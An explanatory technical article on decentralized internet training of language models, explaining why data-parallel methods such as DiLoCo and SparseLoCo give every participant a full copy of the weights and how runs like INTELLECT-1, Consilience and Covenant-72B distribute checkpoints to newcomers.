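# Why decentralized training over the internet exposes model weights to every participant

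## Model weights and training over the internet

Decentralized training builds an AI model on computers that belong to many different people and companies and communicate over the ordinary internet. Each participant contributes a machine or a small cluster, and the training software combines their work into a single model. Since 2024 a handful of startups, chiefly Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis Research, have used the method on language models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. In most of these runs, the training method puts a complete, current copy of the model on every participating machine, regardless of anyone's views about openness.

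### What the weights are

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The model's architecture determines which arithmetic operations happen and in what order, usually in a few dozen successive layers. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that this arithmetic uses. They start out random, and whatever the model learns in training ends up in them. A "10B" model has 10 billion weights, which take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. A 72B model takes up 144 gigabytes, which still fits on a cheap portable drive.

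Running the model also takes its architecture and its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, but neither is hard to obtain. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10B model with the architecture and tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, both of which were already public. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a design in the Llama 3 style with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3. In any case, a machine cannot help train a model without its architecture, so every participant with a full copy of the weights has the rest as well.

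A participant with the full weights effectively has the model. They can run it on rented hardware, alter it with further training and pass it on, and nobody else can switch it off. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that such a participant can capture the model's value without the others, leaving the group with nothing to sell. The researchers work at Pluralis, which has a commercial interest in the problem, but their reasoning holds regardless. Their proposal protects only the weights and leaves the architecture, training settings and data open to everyone.

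AI models are usually classed as closed or open-weight according to who can get a copy of their weights. The owner of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, keeps the weights and sells access to the model through an app or a programming interface. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The files themselves look alike, and a closed model is closed only because its owner keeps every copy on machines that the owner controls.

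### One training step

Training repeats one short procedure, called a step, many thousands of times. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. The software compares the predictions with the tokens that came next and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the model was. (For one token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer, so confident mistakes give the highest loss.) The software then works backward through the layers to find, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. This list of numbers is the gradient. Finally, the software moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, a weight w with gradient g becomes w − ηg, where η, the learning rate, controls how far the weight moves. INTELLECT-1 took roughly 93,000 steps, judging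 by its report, which puts step 74,700 at around 80% of the way through.

In real runs, software called the optimizer applies a more elaborate update rule. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both used a common optimizer, AdamW, on each machine. AdamW keeps two extra numbers for every weight: m, a running average of recent gradients, and v, a running average of their squares. In Covenant-72B, each new m was nine-tenths the old m and one-tenth the latest gradient, while each new v was nineteen-twentieths the old v and one-twentieth the square of the latest gradient. Leaving aside some correction terms, the weight then becomes w − η·m/√v. Averaging the gradients smooths out the noise of single batches, and dividing by √v keeps weights with large or erratic gradients from changing too sharply.

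These running averages are the optimizer state. During training, a machine has to store four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient, m and v. Running the model requires only the weight. At four bytes per number, training takes 160 gigabytes for a 10B model and about 1.15 terabytes for a 72B model, before any space for intermediate results. Participants in Covenant-72B were therefore expected to bring at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data-center chips each. Someone who copies the model needs the optimizer state only to continue training from exactly where the copy left off.

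### Two ways to divide the work

Suppose four nodes, A, B, C and D, are training a 32-layer model on batches of 2,048 text samples. Each node is one participant's machine or cluster.

Under data parallelism, each of the four nodes loads all 32 layers, a complete copy of the model called a replica. Each node computes a gradient from 512 of the samples. The nodes then exchange and average their gradients and apply the same update, so their weights are identical again before the next batch. If the owner of C disconnects it, the other three continue with a smaller batch or larger shares of the batch, and the run slows somewhat. The owner of C keeps the entire model as it stood after the last update.

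Under model parallelism, the nodes divide the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, the most relevant kind here, A holds layers 1 to 8, B holds 9 to 16, C holds 17 to 24 and D holds 25 to 32. A processes the text through its layers and sends the intermediate results (the activations) to B, which does the same and passes its results to C, and C to D. D produces the predictions and computes the loss. The error signal then travels back from D to A, and each node computes the gradient for its own eight layers and updates only those. If the owner of C leaves, training stops until someone else takes over layers 17 to 24. The owner of C keeps only a block from the middle of the model, which takes in and returns activations and cannot produce text.

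The two methods combine easily. A and B could both hold layers 1 to 16 while C and D hold the other half. This gives two copies of each stage, so the run can survive the loss of any one node. Large data centers mix several such schemes. Meta combined four kinds of parallelism to train its 405B Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026).

A node often has more than one chip, but the security of the weights depends on how the model is divided between owners, not between chips. In Covenant-72B, the software split each replica across a participant's eight or more chips. No single chip held the full model, but the participant owned all the chips and so had every piece.

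### One owner or many

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) also use that line to separate distributed from decentralized training in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, an AI governance paper which argues that policy discussions often conflate the two. In their usage, distributed training takes place at several physically distant sites under one central entity, and they give GPT-4.5 as an example. Companies train this way mainly because a single site can rarely supply enough electricity for the largest runs. Decentralized training uses computing power contributed by a community, and their example is INTELLECT-1. They sort runs by the number of parties and the number of places, which gives four categories, but they know of no run in which many parties kept their machines in one place.

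Their definition of decentralized training also requires that no central entity coordinate the run, a condition that fits the actual cases badly. INTELLECT-1 admitted only approved providers, and its nodes reported to a master key-value store every two seconds. Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol is fully decentralized yet. A network can also restrict who joins even if no central entity coordinates its runs. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes a network in which programs on the Solana blockchain coordinate the runs "with no human intermediary", yet Lidin and colleagues class the network's largest run, Consilience, as open to whitelisted participants only.

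In the definition, coordination matters less than control of the machines for determining who ends up with the weights. A company that trains across five of its own data centers may well place a full replica in each, as an internet run does, but all five copies are under the company's security, and the people who can reach them are its own staff and contractors. When the five replicas are on machines that belong to five strangers, each stranger has a copy, however tightly a coordinator directs the training.

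### The main runs

| Run | Date | Size | Who could join | Full weights on each node? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | October–November 2024 | 10B | Approved providers: 30 in all, up to 14 nodes at a time | Yes |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | Released May 2025 | 32B | Anyone, to generate answers; trusted nodes computed the updates | Yes |
| Consilience (Nous Research, Psyche network) | 2025 | 40B | Approved participants | Yes |
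| Pluralis 7.5B | 2025 | 7.5B | Anyone; over 1,700 consumer GPUs took part | No, one stage each |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | Under way in December 2025, reported March 2026 | 72B | Anyone with suitable hardware; at least 70 participants | Yes |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6B | Anyone with suitable hardware; 330 contributor nodes | No, one stage each |

INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B all used data parallelism to pre-train a model from random weights. INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo, a form of data parallelism in which the nodes train alone for many steps between exchanges, and Covenant-72B used a descendant of it. Consilience saved bandwidth with a different method, DeMo, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) also classifies as data parallelism. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience were open only to whitelisted participants. Covenant-72B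 was permissionless, so anyone who could supply the hardware could join without a coordinator's approval, though a scoring system then determined whose work counted in each round.

INTELLECT-2 also belongs in the table because its volunteers needed the whole model to run it, even though they did not update it. The project started from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model, and improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. According to *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), volunteers' machines only produced the attempts, while Prime Intellect's trusted nodes updated the model. The volunteers downloaded the model again as it changed.

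Pluralis is the exception, because it gives each contributor only part of the model. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes the 7.5B run, in which a newcomer received only the weights and optimizer state of its assigned stage. The larger 2026 run split its model into seven stages and worked the same way. Avraham and colleagues write that in this run "no single party ever possesses the full weights". That is true of a contributor who runs one node, but it is harder to reconcile with Pluralis's own role. The company alone ran the first and last stages and kept four nodes in each of the five between, so its machines together covered the entire model.

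None of these models is near the frontier. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest internet pre-training runs had used about a thousand times less computation than the biggest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for the earlier runs. Lidin and colleagues found that it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Epoch AI estimated that decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but still did not expect them to catch up this decade.

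So far, the copies on participants' machines have done the coordinators little harm, because they meant to give the weights away. Prime Intellect and Covenant AI published theirs, and PsycheFoundation offers checkpoints (saved files of the weights) of Consilience for download. Because participants already have the weights, the arrangement becomes a problem once a coordinator wants to withhold a model, whether to charge for access, to finish safety tests before release, or because the tests went badly.

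## Why every node needs the whole model

In data parallelism, each node computes a gradient from its own share of the text, and that calculation runs through every layer of the model. A coordinator therefore cannot keep the model private by sending each node only some of the weights.

### What a gradient depends on

The smallest useful example is a model with two layers and one weight in each. The first layer turns the input x into h = w₁x, and the second turns h into the prediction y = w₂h. If the right answer is t and the loss is ½(y − t)², the gradients are:

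- for w₁: (y − t) · w₂ · x
- for w₂: (y − t) · w₁ · x

Each gradient contains the other layer's weight. Suppose that x = 2 and t = 2, and that a node has w₁ = 3 but lacks w₂. The node can compute h = 6, but without w₂ it can't compute a prediction to compare with t or work out how much a change in w₁ would affect that prediction. If w₂ = 0.5, the prediction is 3, which is too high by 1, so the gradient is 1 for w₁ and 6 for w₂.

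A language model with billions of weights works the same way. The gradient for layer 20 of a 32-layer model combines activations from the layers below with an error signal from the layers above. A node needs layers 1 to 19 to produce those activations, layers 20 to 32 to reach a prediction, and layers 21 to 32 again to carry the error back to layer 20. A node that works alone therefore needs all the layers. If it lacks some, another node can compute them and pass on the results, but the two nodes are then running a pipeline.

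Each node also needs the weights in readable form. Encryption can protect a file in transit or on the node's disk, but the chips multiply activations by the actual weights, so ordinary training software has to decrypt them first. The copy must be fairly recent too, because a gradient is the slope of the loss at one particular set of weights. A node with month-old weights would compute improvements to an outdated model.

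(Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their weights for each token, and Epoch AI lists experimental systems that put different experts on different nodes. INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B are all dense models, in which every token passes through the full set of layers.)

### From data parallelism to DiLoCo

In ordinary data parallelism, N nodes average their gradients at every step:

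g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here gᵢ is the gradient that node i computed on its own portion of the batch. If the portions are equal in size, g equals the gradient of the whole batch, so the N nodes together get the same result as a single machine processing the whole batch. Every node applies the same g, which keeps the replicas identical without the nodes having to send one another the weights.

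The nodes have to exchange g at every step, and g has as many entries as the model has weights. Epoch AI calculated that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years to train this way over home connections with 60 megabits per second of upload speed. INTELLECT-1's nodes had faster connections, between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits per second. By the same calculation, sending and receiving 10 billion four-byte gradients over the slowest of these would take about 21 minutes, while computing one step took a node about 23 seconds.

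Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, dealt with this by letting the nodes train alone for long stretches. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and the work came from Google DeepMind. One round goes as follows:

1. All nodes start from the same weights θ, and each saves a copy.
2. Each node takes H inner steps with AdamW on its own data, without contacting the others. The replicas drift apart, and node i ends up with weights θᵢ.
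3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the saved ones. The result, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The nodes exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them into Δ.
5. Each node goes back to its saved copy and takes one outer step with Nesterov momentum. It updates a running total of past rounds, u ← βu + Δ, and then the weights, θ ← θ − α(Δ + βu).
6. The new θ replaces whatever each node had reached by itself, and the next round begins.

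In a round with four nodes, a weight that starts at 0.50 might end the inner steps at 0.46, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.47 on the four replicas. The pseudo-gradients are then 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03, which average to 0.03. With β = 0.9, α = 0.7 and no momentum from earlier rounds, u becomes 0.03, and the weight moves to 0.50 − 0.7 × (0.03 + 0.027), or about 0.46. Simply averaging the replicas would have given 0.47. Momentum moves the weight further in a direction that the nodes agree on. In one later test on a 512-million-parameter model, removing momentum raised DiLoCo's final loss from 2.76 to 2.87.

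Every node does this arithmetic with the same saved copy, average and u, so all the replicas are identical again.

DiLoCo therefore depends on complete replicas even more than ordinary data parallelism does. Between exchanges, an INTELLECT-1 node ran 100 inner steps on its own, which took about 38 minutes. Each step ran data forward and backward through the whole model, so a node missing some layers would have had to contact the node that held them on every pass. DiLoCo is designed to avoid that traffic.

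### How well the method works

The original experiments used models of at most 400 million parameters. In the main one, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model with H = 500 and reached a perplexity of 15.02. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) Ordinary data parallelism, with the same data and computation but 500 times the communication, reached 15.30. Communicating less often raised perplexity only slightly, by 2.9% when H increased from 50 to 1,000.

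Descriptions of DiLoCo still often cite 500 steps between synchronizations, but that figure did not carry over cleanly to larger models. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) reproduced the result at 150 million parameters and then trained a 1.1B model on four workers. The larger model reached a perplexity of 10.52 with data parallelism, 10.76 with DiLoCo synchronizing every 125 steps, and a worse 11.14 with DiLoCo synchronizing every 500. The researchers suspected that larger batches caused the gap at 500 steps, because they meant that the nodes synchronized a quarter as often for the same amount of text. Prime Intellect chose 100 steps for INTELLECT-1, which its report calls conservative, and Covenant AI used 30.

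The most systematic comparison is more encouraging. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tuned DiLoCo and data parallelism separately at seven model sizes, with H = 30. With eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% worse than data parallelism's at 35 million parameters but only 1.1% worse at 2.4 billion. With two replicas, its loss was slightly better at 2.4 billion, and further runs at 4 and 10 billion parameters confirmed the prediction that DiLoCo would outperform data parallelism.

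The method works better with larger models and worse with more replicas. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight hurts training about as much as using 1.5 times less computation. It also suggests that 10,000 nodes might need six times the computation of centralized training, though that is a very long extrapolation from a trend measured on at most eight replicas. A coordinator therefore has some reason to prefer a few large nodes to many small ones. Fewer people would then have a copy of the model, but each copy would still be complete.

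### What one node has in memory

For a 10B model at four bytes per number, a DiLoCo node stores the following, before any space for activations:

| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| Working weights | 40 GB |
| Gradient | 40 GB |
| AdamW's average of gradients, m | 40 GB |
| AdamW's average of squared gradients, v | 40 GB |
| Saved copy of the weights from the last outer step | 40 GB |
| Outer momentum, u | 40 GB |
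| Total | 240 GB |

Ordinary data parallelism needs only the first four rows, or 160 GB, so DiLoCo increases the total by half. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) gives the increase as two-thirds because it leaves out gradients.

A DiLoCo node thus holds two copies of the model. The GPUs update the working copy every few seconds as they train. The saved copy is the shared model as of the last exchange, and it stays unchanged until the next one. INTELLECT-1's software kept this copy in the node's main memory, along with the outer momentum, to leave room on the GPUs. Someone with control of the machine could therefore read the latest shared model at any point in the 38 minutes between exchanges without disturbing the training.

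### Splitting a replica inside one node

Few GPUs can hold 160 GB alone, so the software usually spreads each replica over all the GPUs in a node. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) for this. With eight GPUs, each stores an eighth of the weights, gradients and optimizer state, which comes to 20 GB for the 10B model. Just before computing a layer, the GPUs gather its missing parts from one another over the fast links inside the node. They run their data through the complete layer, discard the gathered parts and move on to the next layer.

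"Sharded" here describes how the GPUs store the model between uses. Every GPU still computes with every layer, as the gradient argument requires. Sharding also hides nothing from the node's owner, who has all the parts, and the training software already assembles them whenever it saves a checkpoint. In INTELLECT-1, writing a checkpoint to disk took 60 seconds.

Running FSDP across machines with different owners would not help either. Each machine would receive every layer in turn at every step, so a participant who saved them would have the full model after a single pass. FSDP would also need far more bandwidth than the data parallelism it replaced.

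### Smaller messages

Researchers have found several ways to cut DiLoCo's traffic between nodes further, sometimes to a few percent of the original, but each node still holds a full copy of the model.

Quantization sends each number with fewer bits. In INTELLECT-1, the software computed the mean and standard deviation σ of each block of the pseudo-gradient, divided the range from 6σ below the mean to 6σ above it into 256 buckets, and sent each value's bucket number in place of the value. This takes one byte per entry rather than four, and together with H = 100 it cut communication by a factor of 400. Streaming DiLoCo used four bits per entry, with no visible loss of quality at a billion parameters. Quantization doesn't make the model itself less precise. As Jaghouar and colleagues point out in the INTELLECT-1 report, nodes quantize the change in the weights over a round, and each node applies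 that change to weights it already has in full precision.

Sparsification leaves most of the entries out altogether. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B. Each node keeps a buffer e of changes that it has not yet sent. At the outer step it adds its new pseudo-gradient to a slightly shrunken e, picks the k largest entries in each chunk of 4,096, rounds them to two bits and sends them:

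sent = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ)), then e ← βe + Δ − sent

Here Q is the rounding, and β is 0.95. If a chunk had four entries, 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.05, and k were 1, the node would send the 0.9, rounded, and save the others for later rounds. The buffer replaces the outer momentum and needs the same amount of memory. The researchers found that combining top-k with DiLoCo's usual momentum worked badly.

SparseLoCo sends far less data than ordinary data parallelism. When training a 512-million-parameter model on eight replicas, data parallelism sent about 1 GB at each of 2,445 steps, or 2.5 TB per replica. SparseLoCo sent 17 MB at each of 163 outer steps, or 2.8 GB per replica, and its final loss was almost the same (2.70, compared with 2.69).

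Nodes can keep complete copies of the model in sync while exchanging only 3% of an update, because they all start from the same saved weights and apply the same averaged message. If no node sends an entry for a weight, that weight stays unchanged on every replica. The method works only because each node already has the weights that the messages leave out.

Consilience used DeMo, which also reduces traffic between nodes, but by a different method. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the nodes communicate after every step. Each node keeps its own running total of past gradients, breaks it into blocks and rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, much as the JPEG format does with pictures. It sends only the strongest patterns and subtracts them from its total, so that weaker ones can build up until they are strong enough to send. On a 300-million-parameter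 model, this cut each GPU's traffic from 637 to 7.5 megabytes per step without hurting accuracy. The method again assumes workers "each holding synchronized copies of parameters".

### Different timing

Streaming DiLoCo also spreads the exchange over time by dividing the layers into groups, called fragments, and synchronizing one fragment after another. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the nodes exchange changes to one half of the layers at steps 100, 200 and 300, and to the other half at steps 150, 250 and 350. The total traffic stays the same, but the peak is half as high. Nodes also keep training while a message is in transit, and merge the result a few steps later. In a simulation with a 100B model, the full method kept the chips busy 95% of the time on a link of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while ordinary data parallelism needed 300 gigabits per second to do the same.

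The method splits only the messages between nodes into fragments. Each node still trains all the layers at every step, including during exchanges. A node can move most of its saved copy and outer momentum off the GPUs until they are needed, but only to the same machine's main memory.

Sending the layers in turn seems to help keep training stable as well as smooth the traffic. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), a 1.5B model that kept training during its exchanges, without using fragments, became unstable and diverged after about 900 steps. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) describes a related variant that runs the whole exchange in the background and applies the averaged pseudo-gradient late.

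In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the newest large study, a Google team led by Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush, Yani Donchev and Zachary Charles removed the requirement that nodes, here called learners, keep pace with one another. At each step, a central program called the syncer collects one of the model's 24 fragments from whichever learners are ready, combines their versions and sends back the result, so a learner that crashes or falls behind doesn't hold up the rest. With eight learners, the method matched ordinary data parallelism on standard benchmarks at sizes up to 9 billion parameters. Each learner has its own copy of the model, and the syncer maintains the global weights. If separate owners ran such a system, whoever operated the syncer would also have a complete copy.

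### Replicas that differ, and replicas in pieces

In all these methods, the nodes work toward one shared set of weights. *NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) does not require this. The method comes from Gensyn, a company that builds decentralized computing networks. Each node synchronizes with one randomly chosen partner at a time. The two average their pseudo-gradients, and each also moves its weights part of the way toward the average of the pair's weights. Because the partners change from round to round, information spreads through the whole network. The replicas never all match exactly, but they draw closer together as the learning rate falls toward the end of training.

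Despite small differences between the copies, every participant ends up with a complete model that works about as well as anyone else's. NoLoCo requires partners to send each other their weights along with their pseudo-gradients, which DiLoCo does not. On a 6.8B model, NoLoCo reached a perplexity of 17.5 on text from Reddit, compared with 18.0 for DiLoCo and 16.1 for fully synchronized training. Both decentralized methods might have done better with their own settings, since Kolehmainen and colleagues took the batch size and learning rate from a study of ordinary training.

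That 6.8B model also shows a way to split up a replica. It was trained on 64 accelerators arranged as 16 replicas of four pipeline stages each, so each accelerator held only one stage. If 64 different people had owned the accelerators, each would have had about a quarter of the layers. This split comes from pipeline parallelism, not from pairwise averaging. With one stage per replica, NoLoCo puts the entire model on every node. Splitting the model would also have given weak protection. NoLoCo routes data randomly, so any copy of stage one may feed any copy of stage two, and stages from different replicas have to work together. Four owners with different stages could therefore have assembled a working model.

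A mixed design gives some participants the whole model and others only part of it. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, by Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on Covenant-72B, extends SparseLoCo to participants with weaker hardware. A participant with a large, well-connected cluster trains a full replica as before. Smaller participants form a group that runs a single replica over the internet, with each member handling one stage. That replica joins the outer step like any other. The smaller participants never receive the full model during training, but every participant with enough hardware to run a replica alone still does.

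### Why the projects accepted this

Pipelines can keep the whole model off any one node, but INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B did not use them. Their coordinators meant to publish the weights anyway, and they also had a practical reason to avoid pipelines, which looked decisive for a long time.

Neighboring stages in a pipeline have to exchange activations and equally large gradients on every pass. In Covenant-72B's training run, each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per inner step, and the model represents each token by 8,192 numbers between layers. If the participants had split the model into pipeline stages, each boundary between two of them would have carried about 6.4 gigabytes forward and another 6.4 back per inner step, at two bytes per number. Each direction would have taken over a minute and a half on a link of 500 megabits per second. SparseLoCo instead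 let the participants exchange one heavily compressed message every 30 inner steps.

Data parallelism also tolerates unreliable participants better. Jaghouar and colleagues noted that averaging works with any number of nodes, in any order, and that keeping a full copy on each node avoids complicated tracking of which node has which part. INTELLECT-1 started with 4 nodes and grew to 14, with nodes joining and leaving during the run. The team went back to a checkpoint when 4 of 12 nodes vanished at once, but losing fewer nodes did not stop the run.

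The bandwidth objection has since weakened a good deal. In 2025, researchers at Pluralis shrank the activations by restricting certain weight matrices so that whatever the layers add to a token's representation lies in a fixed subspace with k dimensions, where k is far smaller than the model's width. A stage can then send k numbers per token, and the next stage can recover the full activations exactly. *Subspace Networks* (2025) reports a test with an 8B model split into 32 stages, on machines in North America, Europe and Asia with links of 60 to 350 megabits per second. Training ran as fast as on machines in one cloud region with links roughly a hundred times faster. Without the compression, it was 13 times slower.

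The restriction can reduce quality somewhat. When Obeidi and colleagues combined it with SparseLoCo on a 512-million-parameter model and sent an eighth as many numbers as usual, the loss rose from 2.73 to 2.84, or to 2.82 after some tuning. As Epoch AI explains, though, the computation in each layer grows with the square of the model's width, while the activations grow only in proportion to the width. Nodes training larger models therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

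In *A Third Path*, Pluralis founder Long (2025) wrote that in every decentralized effort of the time, "identical copies of the model exist across all participants", whereas in a model-parallel run each participant would have only a part. Pluralis followed this in September 2025 with a 7.5B volunteer run trained on 36.6 billion tokens. A 13B test followed a year later, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*.

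Another company, Macrocosmos, has used pipelines at a larger scale than any of the data-parallel runs. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an early run that split a 100B model into 16 stages on single GPUs around the world and trained at roughly 65% of the speed of an equivalent data-center setup.

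## How newcomers and onlookers obtain the current weights

Machines join and leave an internet training run. An owner may find a better-paying use for the hardware, or a connection may fail. A node that joins late has to start from the other nodes' current weights, so every run needs a way to distribute its latest weights during training.

### INTELLECT-1: a copy from another node

The launch announcement, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT–1*, invited anyone to contribute computing power, but the company chose the machines. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that people could at first take part only through Prime Intellect's own platform, by renting NVIDIA H100 chips that the company had selected, for around $20 an hour. The firm hosting a rented machine controlled it, but the person paying for it did not necessarily have control. Even approved contributors were not all publicly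 identified. In their report, Jaghouar and colleagues thank Hugging Face and Arcee AI, along with many contributors listed only by their online handles.

An approved node joined as follows:

1. It connected to the run's virtual private network (VPN), which linked the machines through encrypted connections over the public internet. The software that carried messages between nodes worked only on a private network, so a machine outside the VPN could not take part.
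2. The nodes already in the run paused training.
3. The newcomer downloaded the current checkpoint, including the optimizer state, directly from one of them.
4. All nodes resumed training from the same weights.

The download took 30 to 60 minutes, which fits the amount of data. At four bytes per number, the weights, AdamW's two running averages and the outer momentum of a 10B model total 160 GB, which takes about 43 minutes to send at 500 megabits per second. The team used no central store for these files because any active node could supply them. Every node therefore ran software that could send the whole model to another machine on the network.

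Jaghouar and colleagues also built a version that didn't need the pause. The newcomer downloaded the checkpoint while the others kept training, waited for them to finish their inner steps, and joined the next outer step with a pseudo-gradient of zero. This worked, but the loss jumped slightly in the newcomers' first steps. New nodes arrived only every few days, so the team preferred to pause. Still, in this version a node could join an exchange and receive the combined changes of all the others without having done any training.

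If a node sent no signal for six seconds, the software dropped it from the group and stopped sending it updates, but left the files on its disk untouched. At most 14 nodes were active at once, so at any moment at least 16 of the 30 providers had either not yet joined or already left. Those that had left may still have had an older copy of the weights.

### Psyche: download first, then train

Psyche, the network that trained Consilience, started as a permissioned test network. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* asked people who wanted to help train a model to contact the company.

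Psyche divides training into epochs. Elsewhere in machine learning, an epoch is usually one pass through the data, but here it is a block of training steps, for example 500. Nodes can join or leave at the start or end of an epoch, as LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* explains. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the cycle, in which the nodes go by the name of clients:

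1. Waiting: the coordinator program waits until a minimum number of clients have connected.
2. Warm-up: the clients download the model and load it. If some disconnect and too few remain, the run goes back to waiting.
3. Training: the coordinator supplies a random seed that determines which client trains on which data. The clients compute updates and share them, while some of them act as witnesses and confirm that the others are doing their part.
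4. Cooldown: a few clients save a checkpoint, and the run returns to waiting.

During warm-up, a client can get the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, or from the clients already in the run. Some of those clients upload a checkpoint to Hugging Face after each epoch and send its address to the coordinator, which passes it on to newcomers. A newcomer can also request different layers directly from the clients.

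Psyche's replicas are not quite identical because the clients exchange only compressed updates. A newcomer who collects layers from several clients therefore ends up with a model that doesn't exactly match any of theirs. According to Nous Research, the differences are small enough that all the clients' models can be treated as the same in practice.

An onlooker may not need to join, because the Consilience checkpoints on Hugging Face are public, though the site also lets users keep uploads private.

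In a run with private checkpoints, admission would be the only obstacle to obtaining the weights, because Psyche's other checks come after the download. Witnesses check whether clients share their results, and verifiers repeat some of the work to catch cheating, though Nous Research called the practical implementation of verification "still an open problem". Both checks apply to training, so a client that disconnects at the end of warm-up has the whole model and has contributed nothing. Connections between clients are encrypted and authenticated, but each machine generates its own identity key, so authentication confirms which key is at the other end of a connection without identifying its owner.

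### Covenant-72B: a checkpoint and the updates since

Covenant-72B had no approval stage. Its team launched the run on 12 September 2025, according to Templar's post *checkpoint one*.

The system that coordinated the run, Gauntlet, came from an earlier run with a 1.2B model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how it worked there, and a new participant went through roughly these steps:

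1. The participant registered on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays contributors in tokens. The project had "no control over the users that can register or their hardware".
2. The participant set up a bucket, a storage folder with a cloud provider, and posted the keys for reading it on the blockchain.
3. The new node looked up the validator with the highest stake. Validators are machines that score the participants' updates, and their stake is an amount of tokens that they can lose if they score dishonestly. The top validator supplied the location of a checkpoint and a list of the participants whose updates currently counted.
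4. The node downloaded the checkpoint.
5. It applied the updates made since the checkpoint, one after another, until its weights matched everyone else's.
6. It began to train and to upload updates of its own.

A node that restarted after a crash used the same route. Covenant-72B kept Gauntlet and the buckets, though some details may have changed at the larger scale. *v2.1.19* (joellidin, 2026) updated the project's code in January 2026 for the final phase of training, and the settings still specified a stored checkpoint for nodes to start from.

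Nobody vetted a newcomer before it received the weights. The first checks came when it submitted work, and one of them tested whether it had the right weights. In the 1.2B run, each node sent the validator two weights from every tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix) in each round. The validator compared these with its own copy:

sync score = (1 / αN) · Σ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(node)|

Here N is the number of weights sent, and α is the learning rate. In that run, every update moved each weight up or down by exactly α, so the score estimates how many rounds a node has fallen behind. A node that scored above 3 failed the check, and each failure multiplied part of its overall rating by 0.75. Eight failures in a row, with nothing to offset them, would cut that part to about a tenth of its starting value.

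Participants thus had a financial reason to keep a complete and current copy of the model. In a simulation, Lidin and colleagues paused one node for three rounds and then let it continue from its outdated weights. Its rating soon fell behind the others'. They had also tried letting the replicas drift apart somewhat, but gave this up because they could no longer easily tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from a difference between the validator's weights and the participant's.

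The scoring determined whose work entered the model and who received payment, but not who had the weights. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 nodes submitted an update each round, and 16.9 had theirs accepted. The other seven or eight needed the same weights to compute their updates, unless they copied another node's.

### CrowdGPT: a public file

CrowdGPT, a small community project that began in 2026, has the simplest procedure. *Crowd-v1*, the page for its first model, offers the 658-million-parameter model's starting weights as a public download under the permissive MIT license. The client program that volunteers run on their own computers loads the file directly.

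The page lists a SHA-256 checksum for each weight file, a short code computed from the file's contents. After the download, the client can compute the code again, and if the two differ, someone has altered the file or the transfer has damaged it. This is the only check, and it protects the volunteer. Nothing on the page restricts who may download the weights.

Sharing the weights at the start of training reveals nothing, because they are random numbers and the model can't yet produce coherent text. CrowdGPT publishes the seed, 42, that its software used to generate them, so anyone can recreate the file without downloading it. Everything the model learns later has to reach the volunteers' machines some other way.

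### Following a run without training

In data-parallel runs, what the model learns travels between nodes as updates. Covenant-72B's nodes applied each round's combined update with the rule

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α(t) · Δ(t)

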